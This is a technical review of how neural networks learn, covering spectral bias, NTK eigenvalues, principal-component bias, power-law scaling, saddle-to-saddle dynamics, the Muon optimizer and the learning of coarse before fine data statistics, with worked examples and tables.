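Basri, Jacobs and colleagues calculated the eigenvalues for a two-layer ReLU network in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019). For inputs on a circle, the eigenvalue for a wave with k cycles falls as 1/k², so learning time should grow as k², and a wave with ten times as many cycles should take about a hundred times as long to learn. For inputs on the surface of a three-dimensional ball, the predicted exponent for learning time is 3, and it keeps rising with the input dimension.

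To test this, the researchers generated evenly distributed points, labelled them with a single wave or spherical harmonic, and counted the passes through the data until the error fell to 5 per cent of its initial value. They repeated this for different frequencies k and fitted a power of k to the number of passes. They tested two-layer networks and deeper ones, including residual networks, in which shortcuts carry a layer's input past it.

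| Network | Inputs | Predicted power of k | Measured power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers | Circle | 2 | 1.94 |
| Five hidden layers | Circle | 2 | 1.94 |
| Residual, ten hidden layers | Circle | 2 | 2.11 |
| Two layers | Sphere | 3 | 2.87 |
| Residual, ten hidden layers | Sphere | 3 | 3.13 |

The match is surprisingly good, because these networks don't meet the theory's conditions. The theorem behind the prediction requires the number of hidden units to grow with the seventh power of the number of examples. For the 1,001 points on the circle, that factor alone is about 10²¹, but the two-layer network had only 4,000 units. A residual network with cross-entropy loss, which the theory doesn't cover, gave a power of 2.34.

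Basri and colleagues also found that low frequency doesn't guarantee fast learning. Earlier versions of the theory left out bias terms, the constants a network adds to each unit's weighted sum. Without them, a two-layer ReLU network cannot represent any odd frequency from 3 upwards, however many units it has. This is because ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2. The z/2 term contributes only frequency 1, and the |z|/2 term has the same value at opposite points of the circle, so it contains only even frequencies.

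In practice, networks without bias terms made no significant progress on these odd frequencies, even on the training points. When the researchers instead kept the first layer at its random values and solved for the second, a 2,000-unit network could pass through 51 points on the wave cos 3θ, but it used even frequencies that matched the wave only at those points and was far off in between. Adding bias terms makes odd frequencies about as easy to learn as even ones.

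### Principal-component bias

In a model with a single linear layer, f(x) = w·x, the gradient of the output with respect to the weights is the input x. The NTK is therefore Θ(x, x′) = x·x′, which doesn't change during training. Its modes correspond to the principal components of the data, the directions of greatest variation, and each eigenvalue is proportional to the variance along its component. If the variance of the images is 100 times as large along one component as along another, gradient descent learns the weight on the first 100 times as fast.

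Hacohen and Weinshall (2022), in *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models*, proved a similar result for deep linear networks, which have several layers but no activation functions. Early in training, if the hidden layers are wide enough, each step multiplies the error in the weights on component j by about

1 − ηdⱼL

where dⱼ is proportional to the variance along component j, and L is the number of layers. Depth speeds up all the components equally, so the order stays the same. Their proof assumes very wide layers, but the order also appeared in networks with 1,024 units per layer and 3,072 inputs. It disappeared when they whitened the images, which means rescaling the data so that every component has the same variance.

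This effect is different from spectral bias, and a network can have either bias without the other. Principal components depend only on the images. In natural photographs they are closely related to image frequency, because broad patterns of light and dark vary the most. Spectral bias concerns response frequency, which also depends on the labels.

Convolutional networks with nonlinear activations also showed principal-component bias, mainly early in training. Hacohen and Weinshall trained 100 such networks on photographs of small mammals and tested them on images reduced to their first few principal components. Accuracy on images with 1 or 10 components peaked after a few passes through the data and then declined, while accuracy on those with 100 or 1,000 kept rising for longer. The networks apparently relied on the largest components at first and on smaller ones later.

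The researchers also measured how early networks learned each image. The order in linear networks correlated with the order in convolutional ones at 0.85. They then calculated how many principal components a linear classifier needed to get each image right. The convolutional networks tended to learn images that needed fewer components earlier, with a correlation of −0.93 between the number of components and how early the image was learned. Whitening the images made the order less similar across networks, but some similarity remained, so principal-component bias can only be part of the explanation.

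### From exponentials to a power law

Real tasks have a great many modes, and their separate exponential decays can add up to a smooth power law. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, assume that the eigenvalues fall as k⁻ᵇ and the target's energies as k⁻ᵃ, because measured NTK spectra on realistic datasets roughly follow such laws. If the network's output starts at zero, the loss at time t is proportional to

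L(t) = Σₖ k⁻ᵃ exp(−2ηk⁻ᵇt)

The factor of 2 appears because energy is the square of the coefficient. The exponential is close to 0 for modes well below K = (ηt)^(1/b) and close to 1 for modes well above it. At any moment, the network has therefore learned roughly the first K modes, and the loss is about the energy of the rest:

L(t) ≈ Σ_{k>K} k⁻ᵃ ≈ K^(−(a−1))/(a − 1), which is proportional to t^(−(a−1)/b)

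The exponent a must be greater than 1, or the energies would sum to infinity. With a = b = 2, the loss falls as 1/√t, so quadrupling the time doubles K and halves the loss. With η = 1, the full sum gives a loss of 0.063 at t = 100 and 0.031 at t = 400. The mode whose coefficient has just halved is the 12th at t = 100 and the 24th at t = 400.

Late in training, almost all the remaining loss is in the spectral tail, the many modes with small eigenvalues. No single mode's loss follows a power law. Each mode's loss falls gradually, whereas discrete skills, which can produce a similar total loss curve, are learned suddenly.

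Training time, the number of training examples and the size of the model all limit the test loss. In this theory, with unlimited time and a large enough model, the test loss levels off at a floor that falls as P to the power −min(a − 1, 2b), where P is the number of training examples. For a = b = 2, doubling the number of examples halves the floor. The size of the model sets a floor with the same exponent.

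Limited data also slows the approach to the floor. On a finite sample, the modes overlap slightly and no longer evolve separately. Kramp, Lindner and Helias (2026), in *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression*, show that slow modes then slow the learning of all the others. They also show that when the weight updates contain random noise, the error from unlearned modes keeps falling while the error from accumulated noise grows, so the test loss reaches a minimum and then rises. In their model, the best time to stop depends on the noise strength and on how fast the eigenvalues fall, but not on the amount of data.

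### Predicting learning curves from raw data

The power law describes only the slope of a curve. Predicting the error itself requires the eigenvalues, the modes and the target's energy in each mode. Researchers have usually obtained these by computing a large kernel matrix and finding its eigenvectors. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) avoid that step in *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics*. Their learning curves plot test error against the number of training examples, not training time. Their method applies to kernel regression, which gives the same predictions as a trained, infinitely wide network if the kernel is the NTK.

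The method starts from the covariance matrix of the images, which gives the principal components and the variance γᵢ along each. Let zᵢ be an image's position along component i, rescaled to have a variance of 1. The proposed modes are products of Hermite polynomials in these coordinates. Hermite polynomials are orthogonal for data with a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, and the first three are 1, z and (z² − 1)/√2. A mode with degree αᵢ in component i has the eigenvalue

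λ = c_ℓ · γ₁^α₁ · γ₂^α₂ · …

where ℓ is the total degree and c_ℓ is a number that depends on the kernel. Suppose that the first two variances are 0.5 and 0.1, and that c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0.1. The eigenvalues are then 0.5 for z₁, 0.1 for z₂, 0.025 for the second-degree polynomial in z₁, and 0.005 for the product z₁z₂. The formula thus contains both principal-component bias and a preference for simple functions.

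Karkada and colleagues then use 80,000 labelled images to estimate each mode's coefficient, which is how much of the target lies in that mode. Real images aren't exactly Gaussian, so the polynomials overlap slightly, and they have to remove the overlap before measuring the coefficients. Finally, they use an established formula to predict the test error from the eigenvalues and coefficients.

They tested the predictions on CIFAR-5m (five million synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10), SVHN (house numbers from street photographs) and a version of ImageNet reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. The tasks included distinguishing vehicles from animals and odd digits from even ones. The predicted curves closely follow the measured ones, but the evidence is a set of plots, without an overall error figure. For artificial targets made of a single polynomial, the method also predicts how many examples the kernel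 needs to reduce the squared error to 0.5.

The tests on real labels used the Gaussian and Laplace kernels, while the learning curves for the ReLU NTK used artificial targets. The researchers partly whitened the images and scaled them to equal length before using the Laplace kernel or the NTK. Without the scaling, the predictions for the Laplace kernel on real labels failed. The theory also breaks down for kernels that respond only to very close neighbours and for data that are far from Gaussian. It worked less well on MNIST than on photographs, and worst on a table of mushroom characteristics. It works better on complex images than on simple ones because the principal components of complex images are closer to Gaussian.

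### Where ordinary networks depart from the theory

The derivation of exponential decay assumes squared error, small steps of plain gradient descent and a fixed kernel. The power law also assumes that the eigenvalues and energies follow power laws, and that neither data nor model size is a limit. Adam is not plain gradient descent, and cross-entropy mixes the modes. The most important departure from these assumptions is that the NTK of an ordinary network changes as it learns.

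Karkada and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 8,192 units on one Hermite polynomial at a time, using both Gaussian data and CIFAR-5m, and measured how long the squared error took to fall to 0.1. In the fixed-kernel regime, this time was proportional to 1/λ, as the theory predicts. With feature learning, it was proportional to 1/√λ. The networks still learned the modes in the same order, but a mode with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller took only about 10 times as long.

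Feature learning can also change the exponent of the power law. In *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024) analyse a two-layer linear model whose kernel evolves during training. If β = (a − 1)/b is the exponent for a fixed kernel, feature learning raises it to 2β/(1 + β) for hard tasks (β below 1), which they consider more realistic for real data, and leaves it unchanged for easy tasks (β above 1). For a = b = 2, the exponent rises from 1/2 to 2/3, so halving the loss takes 2.8 times as long instead of 4 times. Their experiments with nonlinear networks, on waves around a circle and on images, support this distinction between hard and easy tasks.

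But the preference for low frequencies can also grow stronger as the kernel evolves. In narrow networks on the circle, Kalvankar found that the kernel reached a lower loss by strengthening its lowest-frequency components, while its eigenvectors came no closer to sine waves. The starting kernel would therefore underestimate such a network's preference for low frequencies.

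## When is a component learned in a sudden step?

A network learns a component suddenly when progress on that component speeds up further progress on it. The simplest example is a network with two linear layers that starts from very small weights. Each component stays near zero at first, then rises quickly, and the strongest components rise first. Similar steps appear in some nonlinear networks, but larger starting weights or a different optimizer can remove them.

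### Two linear layers

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out how such a network learns. Its output is W₂W₁x, where x is the list of inputs and W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices of the two layers. A single matrix could compute the same function, but the second layer changes the course of training.

The theory describes a task by its input–output correlation matrix, which holds the average product of each target with each input. Suppose that two uncorrelated inputs have a variance of 1, and that the targets are y₁ = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ and y₂ = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂. The matrix then has rows (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5). Adding and subtracting the targets gives

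y₁ + y₂ = 2(x₁ + x₂) and y₁ − y₂ = x₁ − x₂

The task splits into two separate tasks, one for the sums and one for the differences. A singular value decomposition finds such a split for any matrix. Each part, called a mode, pairs an input pattern with an output pattern, and its singular value σ multiplies the strength of the input pattern to give the strength of the output pattern. Here the singular values are 2 and 1.

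Let s be the factor that the network currently applies to a mode. It is the product of a weight a in the first layer and a weight b in the second. For a loss of half the squared error, gradient descent with very small steps gives

da/dt = b(σ − s) and db/dt = a(σ − s)

where time t is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. If the layers start balanced, with a = b, they stay balanced, and

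ds/dt = 2s(σ − s)

The remaining error is σ − s. Under a fixed kernel, a constant eigenvalue would multiply this error, and it would decay exponentially. Here the multiplier is 2s, which grows as the network learns the mode. When s is close to zero, it barely changes, because the gradient for each layer's weight is proportional to the other layer's weight, and both weights are tiny.

Rearranging the equation and integrating shows that the ratio s/(σ − s) grows as exp(2σt). From a starting strength s₀, this gives

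s(t) = σ / (1 + (σ/s₀ − 1) exp(−2σt))

This is an S-shaped curve that reaches half strength at t = ln(σ/s₀ − 1)/(2σ). With s₀ = 0.001, the mode of size 2 reaches half strength at t = 1.90 and the mode of size 1 at t = 3.45.

| Time | Strength of mode with σ = 2 | Strength of mode with σ = 1 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 4.99 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 4.78 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 0.05 | 1.54 |
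| 3 | 1.98 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 |

With only one layer, ds/dt would be σ − s, and both modes would reach half their final strength at t = 0.69. The order in which the modes are learned therefore comes from the second layer. That order also depends on the targets, whereas under a fixed kernel the targets don't affect a mode's decay rate.

The strong mode takes 1.1 units of time to rise from 10 to 90 per cent of full strength, and the weak mode takes 2.2. These durations don't depend on the starting strength, so they could serve as a test of the theory. The length of the plateau does depend on the starting strength. In the table, the two rises overlap and the squared error never levels off between them. If both modes start at 10⁻⁶ instead, their learning times move to 3.63 and 6.91, but each rise takes as long as before. At t = 4.5 the network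 has learned 97 per cent of the strong mode and less than 1 per cent of the weak one, and the squared error levels off temporarily near 1.

More layers lengthen the plateau. Sabanayagam and Lucey (2026), in *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace*, give the equation for L layers as ds/dt = L s^(2 − 2/L) (σ − s). Making the starting strength ten times smaller adds a fixed delay of about 1.15/σ with two layers, but roughly triples the plateau's length with four.

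These formulas assume uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, balanced layers and modes that do not interfere at the start. Saxe and colleagues checked them on 32 artificial items whose features followed a branching hierarchy. Linear networks with small random starting weights came close to the predicted curves, with some delay because the modes at first competed for the same hidden units. A tanh network also followed the curves fairly well, though Saxe and colleagues warn that this probably depends on the task.

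### Saddle points

A saddle point is a set of weights where the loss has no slope but curves downwards in some directions, so it is not a minimum. In the two-mode example, one saddle is at the origin, where all the weights are zero and the squared error is 5. Another is where the network has learned the strong mode perfectly and the weak one not at all, with a squared error of 1. The gradient is small near a saddle, so training slows there before moving on. In saddle-to-saddle dynamics, training passes close to a series of saddles, each a more complex partial solution than the last.

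Whether a component is learned in a sudden step depends largely on the size of the starting weights. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (Jacot, Ged and colleagues, 2021) studies networks as the width w of their hidden layers grows, with the variance of the starting weights set to w^(−γ). When γ is below 1, a wide network starts very close to a perfect solution and far from any saddle, and its NTK stays fixed. When γ is above 1, it starts close to the saddle at the origin and far from any solution. The same network can therefore learn the same data either with a fixed kernel or in steps, depending on the variance of its starting weights.

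Jacot and colleagues proved only the first move, from the origin to a saddle at which the network has learned a single mode. For networks with more than three layers, they proved that this happens with a probability of at least one half. The rest of the sequence is a conjecture that they support with simulations. In one simulation, a four-layer network was trained to fill in the missing entries of a 10 × 10 matrix with three modes, and its loss plateaued three times.

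### Steps in nonlinear networks

Networks with nonlinear units also have saddles of this kind. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) gives an explanation that covers fully connected, convolutional and attention layers. Suppose a network with one hidden unit has fitted the data as well as one unit can. Adding a second unit with all its weights at zero leaves the output unchanged, and for common kinds of unit the gradient is still zero. The small network's best solution is then a resting point for the larger network too. It is usually a saddle, because growing the second unit's weights could reduce the loss.

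The larger network can also behave like a smaller one while it moves between saddles. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and act as one unit. Zhang and colleagues measure a network's simplicity by counting the units it effectively uses. Each extra unit adds a mode in a linear network, a kink in the output of a ReLU network, a filter in a convolutional network, or a head (a unit that moves information between positions in a sequence) in an attention layer.

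Random starting weights do not lie exactly on such a path, so something must push the network towards it. In two-layer linear networks, the data does this, because the weights grow fastest along the strongest correlation. If that correlation is twice as strong as the next and the weights start at about 0.0001, then when the weights along the first direction reach 1, those along the second are only about 0.01. In a simplified attention layer, the starting weights provide the push, because a head that starts slightly larger outgrows the others. Zhang and colleagues trained six kinds of small network on tasks that needed two effective units, and all six paused at a one-unit solution. The argument for why training follows these paths is partly heuristic, and Zhang and colleagues note that the same architectures can train smoothly from other starting weights.

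For deep ReLU networks, theory covers only the beginning of training. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) studies the fastest way out of the saddle at the origin. Along this route, the largest singular value of the weights in layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as large as any other. This guarantee is weak because the factor is only 2 at layer 16. Other researchers had already observed several plateaus in such networks, but earlier theory for deep nonlinear networks relied on treating them as equivalent to linear ones, according to the paper.

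The target can also create a sequence of steps. *SGD Learning on Neural Networks* considers functions that depend on only a few of d inputs and proposes that training time depends on the "leap", roughly the largest number of new inputs that the network has to learn at once. The function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 1, because each term introduces one new input. The product x₁x₂x₃ alone has a leap of 3. The conjectured training times are about d² for the first function and d³ for the second, so with 100 inputs the product would take about 100 times as long. The paper proves a version of the conjecture for a class of targets and two-layer networks, under a modified training procedure, and shows that the network learns the relevant inputs by moving from saddle to saddle.

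### Learning images without labels

Some of the clearest steps in large networks appear in self-supervised learning, which trains a network without labels. The network turns each image into an embedding, a list of d numbers. Training makes the embeddings of two random crops of the same image similar, while keeping embeddings varied across the dataset.

Simon, Knutins and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning*, first solved a model with one linear layer. They used a simplified form of a loss called Barlow Twins, which compares the embeddings of the two crops. The loss is lowest when each embedding dimension agrees perfectly between crops and is uncorrelated with the other dimensions. In suitable coordinates, it is

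L = Σⱼ (1 − λⱼ)²

where λⱼ measures how far the network has learned dimension j. From small starting weights, λⱼ follows an S-shaped curve from near 0 to 1, with a learning time of about ln(1/λⱼ(0))/(8γⱼ). The number γⱼ is the strength of the corresponding pattern shared by the two crops. The loss starts near d and drops by about 1 as the network learns each dimension.

The model learns in steps although it has only one layer. Its loss depends on products of embeddings, so its weights multiply each other, much as the weights of successive layers do in Saxe and colleagues' network. A simulation with ten embedding dimensions and crops from 500 CIFAR-10 photographs closely matched the predicted curves.

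Simon and colleagues then trained ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, on the STL-10 photograph dataset. They used Barlow Twins and two other self-supervised losses, SimCLR and VICReg. With small starting weights and a low learning rate, the embeddings gained dimensions in distinct steps under all three losses. Steps also appeared at the same times in an earlier layer, which the theory doesn't cover.

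With standard settings, the steps were less distinct. At any moment most dimensions had either grown fully or hardly at all, but under Barlow Twins and VICReg several seemed to grow at the same time. A fourth method, BYOL, showed no steps in the researchers' initial attempts.

The theory was also much better at predicting that steps would occur than at predicting what the network would learn in each one. Predictions from the NTK at the start of training agreed poorly with the ResNet results. The NTK measured after training accounted for slightly more than half of the space covered by the learned embeddings, but a kernel measured that late cannot forecast what the network will learn. Simon and colleagues conclude that stepwise learning should follow from much weaker assumptions than theirs.

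### Muon and the order of learning

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. Muon, which Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, is now common in training large language models, including DeepSeek-V4. It treats the gradient for each weight matrix as a matrix and sets all its nonzero singular values to 1:

G = UΣVᵀ becomes UVᵀ

U and V hold the directions of the gradient, and Σ holds their sizes. If a gradient has singular values of 2 and 0.01, gradient descent moves the weights 200 times as far along the first direction as along the second. Muon moves them equally far along both. In practice, Muon applies an approximation of this operation to a running average of recent gradients. Theorists usually study spectral gradient descent, an exact version without the averaging.

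In the two-layer linear network, the weights a and b of every mode now grow at the same constant speed until the mode reaches its target, so √s = √s₀ + t up to that point. Sabanayagam and Lucey's formulas give the times below for the earlier example with s₀ = 0.001. The same learning rate has different effects under the two optimizers, so only the order and ratios of the times are comparable.

| Optimizer | Mode | Time to half strength | Time to 99 per cent |
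|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | σ = 2 | 1.90 | 3.05 |
| Gradient descent | σ = 1 | 3.45 | 5.75 |
| Muon | σ = 2 | 0.97 | 1.38 |
| Muon | σ = 1 | 0.68 | 0.96 |

The weaker mode now finishes first because it has a shorter distance to cover. The plateau also disappears because a tiny starting strength no longer slows a mode down.

Muon can learn weak modes early without keeping useless ones, because it also removes modes that the target does not contain. If such a mode starts at a strength of 0.01, gradient descent takes 50 units of time to halve it, whereas Muon eliminates it in 0.1 units.

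Rhee, Simon and Karkada (2026), in *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics*, studied the same kind of model starting from small random weights. In their experiments, the weights first lined up with the target's modes, then all the modes grew together. At a constant learning rate, Muon never converged, because its steps stay the same size and keep overshooting the target. It converged once the researchers steadily reduced the learning rate.

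Adam can behave like Muon or like gradient descent. In Sabanayagam and Lucey's idealised version, a mode grows at Muon's constant speed while its gradient is much larger than ε, a small constant that keeps Adam from dividing by zero. When the gradient is much smaller than ε, the mode follows gradient descent. But Adam rescales each weight separately, so this result holds only if each mode corresponds to individual weights.

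### Where equal speeds helped

Learning weak components early helps when they carry information the network needs. In *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025) trained networks on coloured handwritten digits. The colour matched the digit in 99 per cent of the training images, so a network could do well on them from colour alone. The colour was in the strongest components of the images, and the shape was in weaker ones.

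They compared Muon with two optimizers that also fix the size of each update but do not equalise its singular values. All three reached nearly perfect accuracy on test digits with the usual colours. On digits with the opposite colours, Muon was more accurate, especially early in training. It also did better on the rare classes in versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 where common classes had 20 times as many images as rare ones, and its advantage was again largest early on. This fits the linear model that Vasudeva and colleagues analyse, in which gradient descent and its spectral version eventually reach the same solution, so the spectral version has the advantage only if training stops before then.

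A single answer can also require both a weak component and a stronger one. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (Li, Di and colleagues, 2026) studies a one-layer attention model that learns facts such as "the capital of France is Paris". To answer, the model has to use both the subject (France) and the relation (capital). If there are more subjects than relations, each subject appears less often than each relation, and gradient descent learns to use the subject later. With S subjects and R relations, the ratio of the two learning times grows roughly as √(S/R). In an experiment with 64 subjects and 16 relations, the ratio was about 2 under gradient descent, as predicted, and close to 1 under spectral gradient descent.

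Li and colleagues also tested sign descent, a simplified form of Adam that keeps only the sign of each weight's gradient. It produced a long delay, no delay or the reverse order, depending on which vectors represented the words. This choice did not affect gradient descent or its spectral version, as long as the vectors were orthogonal and of equal length.

### Where the simple-first order mattered

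Learning one mode at a time can lead a network to a simple rule that covers many cases. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) built a task with seven input sources and seven output destinations, connected through one shared linear layer. Each source represented the numbers 1 to 4 in its own code, and each number always had the same correct answer. The networks trained on only 14 of the 49 combinations of source and destination.

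Stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on small random batches) and spectral gradient descent both fitted the training combinations perfectly. The network trained with stochastic gradient descent also gave correct answers for the 35 unseen combinations. Its shared layer used about four modes, which is all the task needs. The network trained with spectral gradient descent used many more modes and failed on most of the unseen combinations, apparently because it had memorised each training combination separately.

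A small two-layer transformer, the type of network behind language models, showed a similar difference under full Muon. The researchers trained it to continue sequences that count around a cycle of eight numbers in jumps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3, then tested it on jumps of −2. After ordinary gradient descent, it handled these nearly as well as jumps of 2, but after Muon it did poorly. Reordering the training data did not improve the Muon result, but forcing the weights to learn in sequence did. This supports the idea that the order of learning caused the difference, although both tasks are tiny and the researchers designed them to have a shared rule.

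In another test, each image of a handwritten digit contained an added pixel whose position indicated the correct label. Dragutinović and colleagues measured the best accuracy each network reached on digits without the pixel. When the pixel was faint, ordinary gradient descent did better than Muon because it first learned the digits' shape, which was the stronger feature. When the pixel was bright, gradient descent concentrated on it and Muon did better. The coloured digits resemble this second case because colour was the stronger feature. Dragutinović and colleagues conclude that neither optimizer is always better at avoiding misleading features.

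The ranking also changed between two small transformers in *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (Beneventano, Abdelmoneum and Poggio, 2026), a study that an AI system carried out and wrote up from its authors' prompts and reviews. Muon reached a lower validation loss than AdamW, a common variant of Adam, on Shakespeare text, but AdamW did better on CIFAR-10 images. On the text, AdamW's weight matrices came to rely on fewer directions, while Muon's kept using many. On the images, neither optimizer's matrices narrowed to fewer directions in this way. Equal updates may therefore help mainly when a task needs many directions at once, but Beneventano and colleagues regard two small comparisons as only suggestive.

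## Do networks learn coarse statistics of the data before fine ones?

Image classifiers and language models usually learn coarse statistics before fine ones. Early in training, their outputs depend mainly on simple averages, such as the typical value of each pixel or the frequency of each word. Later they depend on patterns that involve more pixels or words at once. Researchers call this the distributional simplicity bias. It is less clear whether networks learn simple patterns first because they are simple or because they also tend to be common.

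### Orders of statistics

The first-order statistics of a set of images are the means, which are the average values of each pixel. The second-order statistics are the covariances, which measure how pairs of pixels vary together. The covariance of two pixels is the product of their deviations from their means, averaged over all the images. Higher-order statistics are averages of products of three or more values. All these averages are moments of the data, and a moment's order is the number of values in the product.

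Two classes can match in every low-order statistic and still differ. Suppose each image has three pixels, each +1 or −1. The product of the three is always +1 in class A and always −1 in class B, and all arrangements within a class are equally likely. In both classes, every pixel averages 0, and so does the product of every pair. Only the average product of all three pixels separates the classes.

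For text, the equivalents are the frequencies of single tokens (unigrams), pairs of neighbouring tokens (bigrams) and longer runs (n-grams). In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) proved that these frequencies are moments. Their example has a two-word vocabulary in which "apple" is (1, 0) and "pear" is (0, 1), so "apple apple pear" becomes (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1). The average of the first number over many sequences is the frequency of "apple" in first place. The first number times the fourth is 1 if a sequence begins "apple pear" and 0 otherwise, so the average of this product is the frequency of that bigram at the start of a sequence. In general, the average product of k numbers from different positions is the frequency with which k particular tokens occur together in those positions.

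### Training on imitation images

If a network uses only coarse statistics at first, removing the fine ones from its training data should not affect early training. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (*Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, 2023) tested this with three imitations, or clones, of the CIFAR-10 photographs. For the first clone, they drew each class's images from a Gaussian distribution that matched the class's means and covariances but had no further structure. They generated the other two clones with neural networks, one clone more realistic than the other.

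They trained ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, on each clone and on the real photographs, always from the same starting weights, and tested every version on real photographs. For about the first 50 steps, the network trained on the Gaussian clone was as accurate as the one trained on real photographs. With the other two clones, the match lasted about 1,000 and 2,000 steps. Fully connected networks, other convolutional networks and a transformer gave similar results.

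The result for the Gaussian clone is the easiest to interpret because the two realistic clones don't correspond to exact orders. A distribution with any structure beyond its covariances has structure at infinitely many orders, so no clone can have structure only up to the third.

A network with a single unit shows why networks might learn low-order statistics first. One can expand its gradient in powers of w·x, the weighted sum of its inputs. While w·x is small, the lowest power dominates, and it depends only on the difference between the class means. The next power brings in the covariances, and a later one brings in fourth-order statistics. Refinetti and colleagues trained such a unit to separate two rectangles of points, and its weights turned towards the corresponding solutions in that order.

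But small starting weights cannot fully explain this order. A ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, started with large, strongly correlated weights but still learned CIFAR-10's coarse statistics before its fine ones.

### Testing on edited images

Belrose and colleagues reversed this design. They trained networks on real images and tested them on artificial ones, which shows what a normally trained network relies on at each step of training. They reasoned that if a network uses only low-order statistics, giving an image from one class the low-order statistics of another should make the network assign it to the second class. Removing all higher-order information should also not reduce the network's accuracy.

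For the first test they used optimal transport, which finds the smallest average change that turns one distribution into another. For a single pixel, the formula is

x′ = m_B + (s_B/s_A)(x − m_A)

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation in classes A and B. If the pixel has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1 in class A, and 0.6 and 0.2 in class B, a value of 0.35 becomes 0.6 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.7. For whole images, a matrix takes the place of the ratio, so that the covariances match as well.

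The researchers trained two modern image architectures, ConvNeXt V2 and Swin Transformer V2, for 65,536 steps. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so a network unaffected by the edits would choose the new class less than 10 per cent of the time. After about 1,000 steps, ConvNeXt chose it more than 40 per cent of the time when the edit changed both means and covariances.

The second test used maximum entropy distributions, which are the most random ones that have the required statistics. If those statistics are the means and covariances, the distribution is Gaussian. Images that kept only first-order information had each pixel drawn independently from that pixel's range of values in the class. Accuracy on these independent-pixel images peaked earlier and lower than on the Gaussian ones. Early in training, some networks did better on independent-pixel images than on real photographs. Later, accuracy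 on the artificial images fell, often below 10 per cent.

The pattern varied between datasets. On MNIST there was little decline, probably because artificial digits with the right means and covariances already look realistic. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, no network ever beat chance on first-order images. Belrose and colleagues suggest that the colours, fonts and backgrounds vary so much that first-order features hardly help identify a digit.

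### Why the loss forms a U

When accuracy on coarse images rises and then falls, the loss follows a U-shaped curve. Suppose, for example, a classifier chooses between two classes using a coarse feature with weight a and a fine feature with weight b. On real images, both features always favour the correct class, so the margin (the correct class's score minus the wrong class's) is a + b. On coarse images, the fine detail is random, so the fine feature favours the wrong class half the time and the margin is a + b or a − b with equal probability. The loss for a margin m is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), as before.

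| Stage | a | b | Loss on real images | Loss on coarse images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Coarse feature learned | 2 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Fine feature emerging | 2 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Fine feature dominant | 2 | 4 | 0.00 | 1.06 |

At first both losses fall, because the network uses only the coarse feature. As b grows, the loss on real images keeps falling, but on coarse images the fine feature adds noise. Once b is larger than a, the noise can outweigh the coarse feature. The network is then confidently wrong on half the coarse images, and its loss is higher than if it had guessed.

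The network in this example hasn't forgotten anything, since a is still 2, so a U-shaped loss isn't enough to show forgetting. The shape also depends on what replaces the fine feature in the coarse data. If the feature were always zero instead of random, the loss on coarse images would stay at 0.13, and the curve would have a plateau instead of a U.

### From single words to longer patterns

Belrose and colleagues found a similar U-shaped loss curve in Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. They generated unigram text by drawing each token according to its overall frequency, and bigram text by drawing each token according to how often it follows the previous one. The models' loss on both kinds of text reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, then rose until about step 1,000. Loss on unigram text reached its low point first.

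After that the loss fell again, which had not happened with images. Belrose and colleagues attribute this to in-context learning, the ability to pick up patterns from the text so far. A model partway through a unigram sequence could infer that its word order carries no information. At later checkpoints, the largest model's predictions did improve over the course of a sequence, but this evidence is only correlational. In smaller models, the loss rose again towards the end of training.

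The n-grams in these tests cover only neighbouring tokens. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (Rende, Gerace and colleagues, 2024) examines interactions between tokens anywhere in a passage. In a third-order interaction, for example, the combined effect of two words on the prediction of a third differs from the sum of their separate effects.

The clones of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, come from transformers trained on it that can represent interactions only up to a fixed order. Each layer forms weighted sums of the tokens, and the network squares these sums between layers. Each squaring doubles the number of tokens that can be multiplied together. With n layers the highest order is 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1, where the extra 1 is the predicted token, so two, four and six layers give orders of 3, 9 and 33.

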